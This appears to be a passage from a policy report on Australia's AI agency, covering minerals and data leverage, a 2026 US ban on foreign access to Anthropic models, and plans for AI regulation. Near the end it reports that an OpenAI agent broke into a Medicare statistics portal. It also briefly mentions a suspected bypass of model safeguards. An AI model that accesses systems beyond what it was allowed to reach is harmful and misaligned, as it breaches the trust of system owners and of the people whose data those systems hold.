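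Some evidence also counts against the suspicion that Microsoft dictated the result. In April 2022 its president, Brad Smith, publicly asked whether a "Digital Regulatory Commission" would be better than changing laws one at a time. Weaver and O'Connor quoted him but recommended something else. Sponsorship may have more effect on which questions researchers choose to study. A large technology company has little to fear from research into how officials can coordinate, compared with research into whether governments should break it up.

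The Institute has a wider range of funders. Startup Daily listed two federal departments, Atlassian, Microsoft, Salesforce, Adobe, Amazon, Apple and the Australian Computer Society. Weaver argued that this mix prevents "capture by any single group". It makes the Institute less dependent on any one company, but offers less protection when funders want the same thing, and competing companies may all prefer lighter regulation. Weaver said the mix would include philanthropic and charitable money, but none of the listed funders is a philanthropic foundation or a campaign group.

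Some people have also held several roles. David Masters, Atlassian's head of policy, reviewed the 2023 report, advised the Centre and then joined the Institute's board, while his employer helped fund the Institute. Julie Inman Grant has advised the Institute while serving as a regulator. Such connections help an organisation that wants to bring these sectors together, and no public evidence shows that any funder or adviser changed a finding. But one senior public servant told the Centre that regulators had to learn from industry while keeping "the gamekeeper and the poacher" apart, and a think tank that advises on regulation has to do the same.

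Civil society has the least money to spend on taking part. Many of the 2022 interviewees regretted that it was underrepresented, but the second round of research did little to correct this. The 52 organisations that the Centre listed as consulted for the 2023 report included Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Optus and Woolworths, but only two digital rights groups, Digital Rights Watch and Electronic Frontiers Australia, and no children's charity or consumer association. A small charity may have to take someone away from other work to attend a meeting about chatbots, while a large company can send a specialist to every one. The daily payments in the 2023 model would have covered part of the charity's cost, but they depended on a government setting up the forums.

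## AI agency as a guide to AI governance

The Institute's AI Agency Tool is about how much power a country has over AI built mostly by foreign companies, whereas the TPRC Model was about how Australian officials coordinate with one another. The Institute published a draft of the tool in November 2025 and the final version in June 2026, together with an assessment of Australia. It also compared that assessment with the Australian Government's National AI Plan of December 2025.

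### From sovereignty to agency

AI sovereignty usually means a country's control over the AI it depends on, but people use the term for several aims. Hodgman and colleagues give examples ranging from strategic self-reliance to cultural preservation and individual autonomy. These aims call for different policies. A government worried about self-reliance might pay for data centres, while one worried about culture might pay for a model that handles local languages well.

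They mainly object to treating sovereignty as something a country either has or lacks. AI depends on minerals, chips, data centres, data, models and skilled people, and no country controls all of these. If sovereignty requires complete control, almost every country lacks it, and that definition doesn't help a government decide which dependence to reduce first. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, call this the "N-2 problem": if sovereignty means being able to produce AI, only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China can have it.

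The Institute proposes a different goal, AI agency, which it defines as "the power of a country to shape its AI future". A country can have agency over something it doesn't own, for instance because it could switch suppliers or because the supplier needs something in return. The draft proposed replacing the concept of sovereignty with agency, according to the Australian Computer Society's summary, *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2025). The final version more cautiously presents agency as a practical way to pursue sovereignty.

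Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* also suggests "AI agency" as the more useful term. Tabassi (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, similarly recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries use alliances to reduce their risks. So it is fairly safe to say that most countries cannot be self-sufficient in AI, but much harder to measure how much agency a country has.

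### From 103 capabilities to a score

The tool divides AI into six layers and 103 capabilities, two more than in the draft. The capabilities include critical minerals, medical data, public cloud services, regulatory oversight and the ability to build frontier models, meaning the most advanced AI systems. Assessors take each capability through five steps:

1. They rate its maturity, or how far the country has developed it.
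2. They give it a sovereignty rating based on control at home, access through international partnerships, choice (how resilient the country would be if a supplier failed) and leverage (whether the country has a competitive advantage).
3. They judge how scarce the capability is worldwide.
4. They combine these results into an agency score, which measures national competitive advantage.
5. They recommend an action, such as building the capability, maintaining it, using it as leverage or relying on partners.

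The weights in the fourth step greatly affect the score. Australia scores well on any service it can easily buy from American companies if access counts heavily, but badly on the same service if control counts more.

The table below covers critical minerals, where Australia scored very high, and frontier models, where it scored poorly. Only the last row contains the Institute's own results. The other rows apply the tool's headings to facts mainly from *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant 2026), a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, and Asialink's *AI+ implementation and the limits of Australia's minerals leverage*.

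| Heading | Critical minerals | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity | Large mines, but China refines most of the lithium | No Australian developer |
| Control | Australian governments license the mines | American companies hold the models and can withdraw them |
| Access | Agreements with the United States and Japan | Mostly remote use, on the companies' terms and subject to US law |
| Choice | Few refineries outside China | A few American suppliers, or open models that trail them |
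| Leverage | Varies by mineral | Very little |
| Global scarcity | High for minerals processed outside China | Very high |
| The Institute's result | Very high agency | Low competitive advantage |

Scarcity raises both the value of a strength and the danger of a weakness. The Institute advises against spending heavily on frontier models because Australia has little chance of gaining an advantage there. That is sensible advice about where to compete, but it doesn't make Australia's dependence on them less serious. A minister worried about losing access to them should look at the sovereignty rating as well as the combined score.

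### What the Institute found in Australia

More than 250 experts from government, industry, research and civil society contributed to the assessment, which rated Australia's overall AI maturity as "emerging" (Salivio, 2026, *Australia has high AI agency in eight capabilities*). The Institute scored Australia's agency as very high for eight capabilities, high for 58, between high and low for 35, and low for two.

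Five of the top eight are kinds of data: medical, geospatial, demographic, infrastructure, and environment and resources. The others are critical minerals, computer vision models, and international influence. Hawkins, the lead author, concluded that "Australia has valuable cards in its hand".

Australia scores high or very high in 66 of 103 capabilities, which is surprising for a country with an emerging AI sector if the score measures advantage over other countries. As a rich American ally, Australia has good access to foreign technology, which may raise its score even where it has built little itself. Applying the tool to Canada or Singapore would show whether Australia's results are unusual among wealthy countries.

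The comparison with the National AI Plan was favourable overall. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, the Institute found that every significant commitment in the Plan matched the evidence about where Australia should build, maintain or use an advantage. These commitments covered data centres, public cloud, general AI applications, adoption by government and small business, and international engagement.

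But only two of the eight strongest capabilities, geospatial data and international influence, had significant commitments behind them. The Institute wanted more investment or better coordination for the other six. It also identified several broader gaps:

- computing power for the public sector and for public-interest work
- inclusive and discerning adoption of AI
- models that reflect Australia's cultures
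- regulatory oversight.

Two federal departments help fund the Institute, as do Amazon and Microsoft, which sell cloud services. Its finding that the government's priorities are sound would therefore be more convincing with an outside review. The list of gaps does suggest that the Institute was willing to criticise the Plan. A commitment can also match the evidence but be far too small to make a difference.

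### Assets and bargaining power

A country can own something valuable without being able to trade it for what it needs. Merchant argues that an asset gives Australia bargaining power over the United States if the American AI industry cannot work without it, cannot design around it and has few other places to get it. Experts can judge the quality of a mine or a dataset fairly well, but they find it harder to judge what another government would give up for it, because that depends on that government's priorities and alternatives.

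Hawkins has suggested using critical minerals to secure Australia's supply of advanced chips, and compared this with the Prime Minister's use of gas reserves to secure diesel. The comparison is optimistic because the United States wants processed minerals more than ore, and China produces 98% of the world's gallium and refines about 60% of the world's lithium. According to Asialink, roughly 95% of Australian lithium goes through Chinese refineries. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Disruption and opportunity* (2026) describes the hope that Australia will become a major supplier to the United States as "a powerful but tenuous assumption".

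Australia's bargaining position also varies by mineral. Merchant finds that two rare earths, neodymium and praseodymium, are the only minerals for which Australia's projected share of supply outside China is large enough to bargain with. Gallium could join them if Australia added a second refinery at Pinjarra in Western Australia. The tool counts all strategic and critical minerals as one capability, so a single very high score covers both the minerals that might give Australia leverage and those that probably wouldn't.

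Minerals have so far helped Australia get into negotiations about technology, but have not secured guaranteed access to frontier models. In October 2025 Trump and Albanese agreed to develop a Technology Prosperity Deal, a framework for cooperation on technologies such as AI, alongside a critical minerals framework. Merchant takes this as a sign that minerals and defence ties got Australia into the negotiations. By August 2026 the two governments had not finished the deal.

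Data are even harder to trade. An Australian agency cannot easily take back a dataset once it has shared a copy, and a company that fails to get Australian medical records can look for records elsewhere. Hawkins mainly proposed using the data in Australia, to improve health care and emergency management. Those uses are a good reason to invest in the data, but they don't require bargaining with foreign developers.

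Data centres are a more promising asset. American companies are struggling to find enough electricity, and new data centres in Virginia can wait four to seven years for a grid connection. Australia has land, sunshine and a close alliance with the United States. But American cloud companies have promised more investment to India and Japan than to Australia, so Merchant thinks ordinary data centres give Australia little leverage. Hosting the computers that train frontier models might give it more, because few countries have both the energy and the US government's trust.

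Hosting them wouldn't give Australia control over them. GovAI, the platform that provides AI to government agencies, runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon will also operate the government's A$2 billion Top Secret cloud, and Australia has no alternative platform at that classification level. The Institute counts data centres and public cloud among the country's strengths, but they could also be weaknesses in a dispute with the United States.

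### The June 2026 access restriction

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest models from the American developer Anthropic. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it had to "abruptly disable" both models for all its customers to comply (quoted in LBC, 2026), so Americans lost access too.

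The government cited national security but gave Anthropic no details. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The order exempted no allies, not even the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), according to The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*. Many allied governments, banks and companies had spent months arranging access to Mythos and lost it overnight.

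The Institute's final report appeared within days of the order, which was an early test of the report's argument. Australia had minerals, a close alliance and a high agency rating, but it did not get an exemption. This was not a fair test of bargaining power, because the order took effect at once in response to a specific security concern, and Australia had no earlier agreement that guaranteed access.

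Merchant recommends negotiating an exemption for frontier AI before the next restriction. It would be similar to the one under AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, in which the United States accepted Australia's export controls as comparable to its own and allowed defence trade without licences.

The order gives a stronger reason to object to how people rate access, because a country may lose excellent access to a model within two days through no fault of its own or the supplier's. An access rating should therefore reflect whether a foreign government can cut off the supply, as well as how good the current service is. Searches found no official account of when or on what terms the restriction ended, so the order is better evidence of how quickly access can disappear than of how long Australia might have to manage without it.

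### The case for building at home

In October 2026, Australian technology companies and AI experts told a Senate committee that the government should build domestic AI capability "from the ground up" and not rely solely on American companies training their models in Australia, according to Hendry (2026), in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*. They wanted the government to buy from local companies in the national interest, even if it had to bypass free trade agreements.

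After June, it is reasonable to want some AI that the US government cannot switch off. The companies would benefit from those contracts, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Cost is the main difficulty. The most detailed Australian proposal is to spend A$4.5–5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories", but by one estimate, developing frontier models would cost around US$500 billion. France and Canada have backed their national developers, Mistral and Cohere, and both companies have fallen further behind the frontier. Local data centres would still need American-designed chips. Merchant concludes that a lagging Australian model would be too weak to help if the United States restricted access, and that importing would be cheaper if access continued.

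This conclusion is more convincing for some uses than for others. A bank trying to find flaws in its software before attackers do may need the best model available. A department that uses AI to summarise documents could probably manage for months with an older model running on its own computers. A modest local capacity would be useful insurance, even if it never competed with the leading American companies.

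The Institute's call for more public-sector computing power fits this middle position. However, Tabassi warns that sovereign AI projects can turn into protectionism or leave governments with investments nobody uses, so the amount of computing power matters.

The government has mostly tried to bring foreign developers to Australia. In September its cyber chief urged Anthropic and OpenAI to train frontier models there, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026). Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that in November Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence supported the idea, but also wanted reserved computing capacity for domestic use and conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia. Reserved capacity would meet part of the local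 companies' demand without committing Australia to build its own frontier model.

### Safety and binding rules

Agency and safety are different goals, since a country with plenty of bargaining power could use it to get unsafe models sooner. The AI Agency Tool assesses countries, not individual AI systems, so it can help a government see that its regulatory oversight is weak, but it cannot establish whether a particular model is dangerous.

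The Institute named regulatory oversight as a gap in the National AI Plan. Searches found no statement by the Institute specifying which AI rules should be legally binding.

Australian politicians have been debating that question for years. In November 2024 a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI that would explicitly cover large language models (Parliament of Australia, *Final report*, 2024). The National AI Plan relied on existing laws instead.

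The government's position changed in July 2026, when Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI and an Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department. The Office is to coordinate the government's response to AI, a role close to one the Centre had proposed in the TPRC Model, though there is no evidence that the model inspired it. Albanese's argument about data centres matched Collingridge's point about acting early. He warned that Australia could not reopen negotiations "after companies have built whatever they want, wherever they want" (quoted in Middleton, 2026, *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*).

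On 18 June an AI agent developed by OpenAI broke into a Medicare statistics portal, which gave the government a reason to go further. The agent obtained no personal details, but OpenAI did not tell the government until September. On 10 November Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator, which would enforce legislated standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, as The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports.

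Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks and quickly report incidents, including unintended model behaviour. The regulator could penalise companies that broke these rules or refused independent checks of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government had accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One was to consider criminal law reform, and the review suggested making it an offence for developers to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

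These were still plans in late November. The government had not set the penalties or a timetable for legislation, and it intended to consult further before drafting a bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

The Australian AI Safety Institute, a government body, would test the models. It has about A$7.5 million a year, compared with about A$132 million for its British counterpart. Merchant recommends that it concentrate on national security testing, because the United States would value that work most. This focus makes sense if the aim is bargaining power. But the regulator may also need tests for harms that matter more to Australians than to the US government, and the current budget is unlikely to cover both.

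The regulator would also depend on frontier companies wanting Australian customers. Australia is a wealthy but small market, and Merchant already worries that developers short of computing power will serve larger markets first. If the new obligations were expensive, some companies might comply, but others might release their best models in Australia late or not at all.
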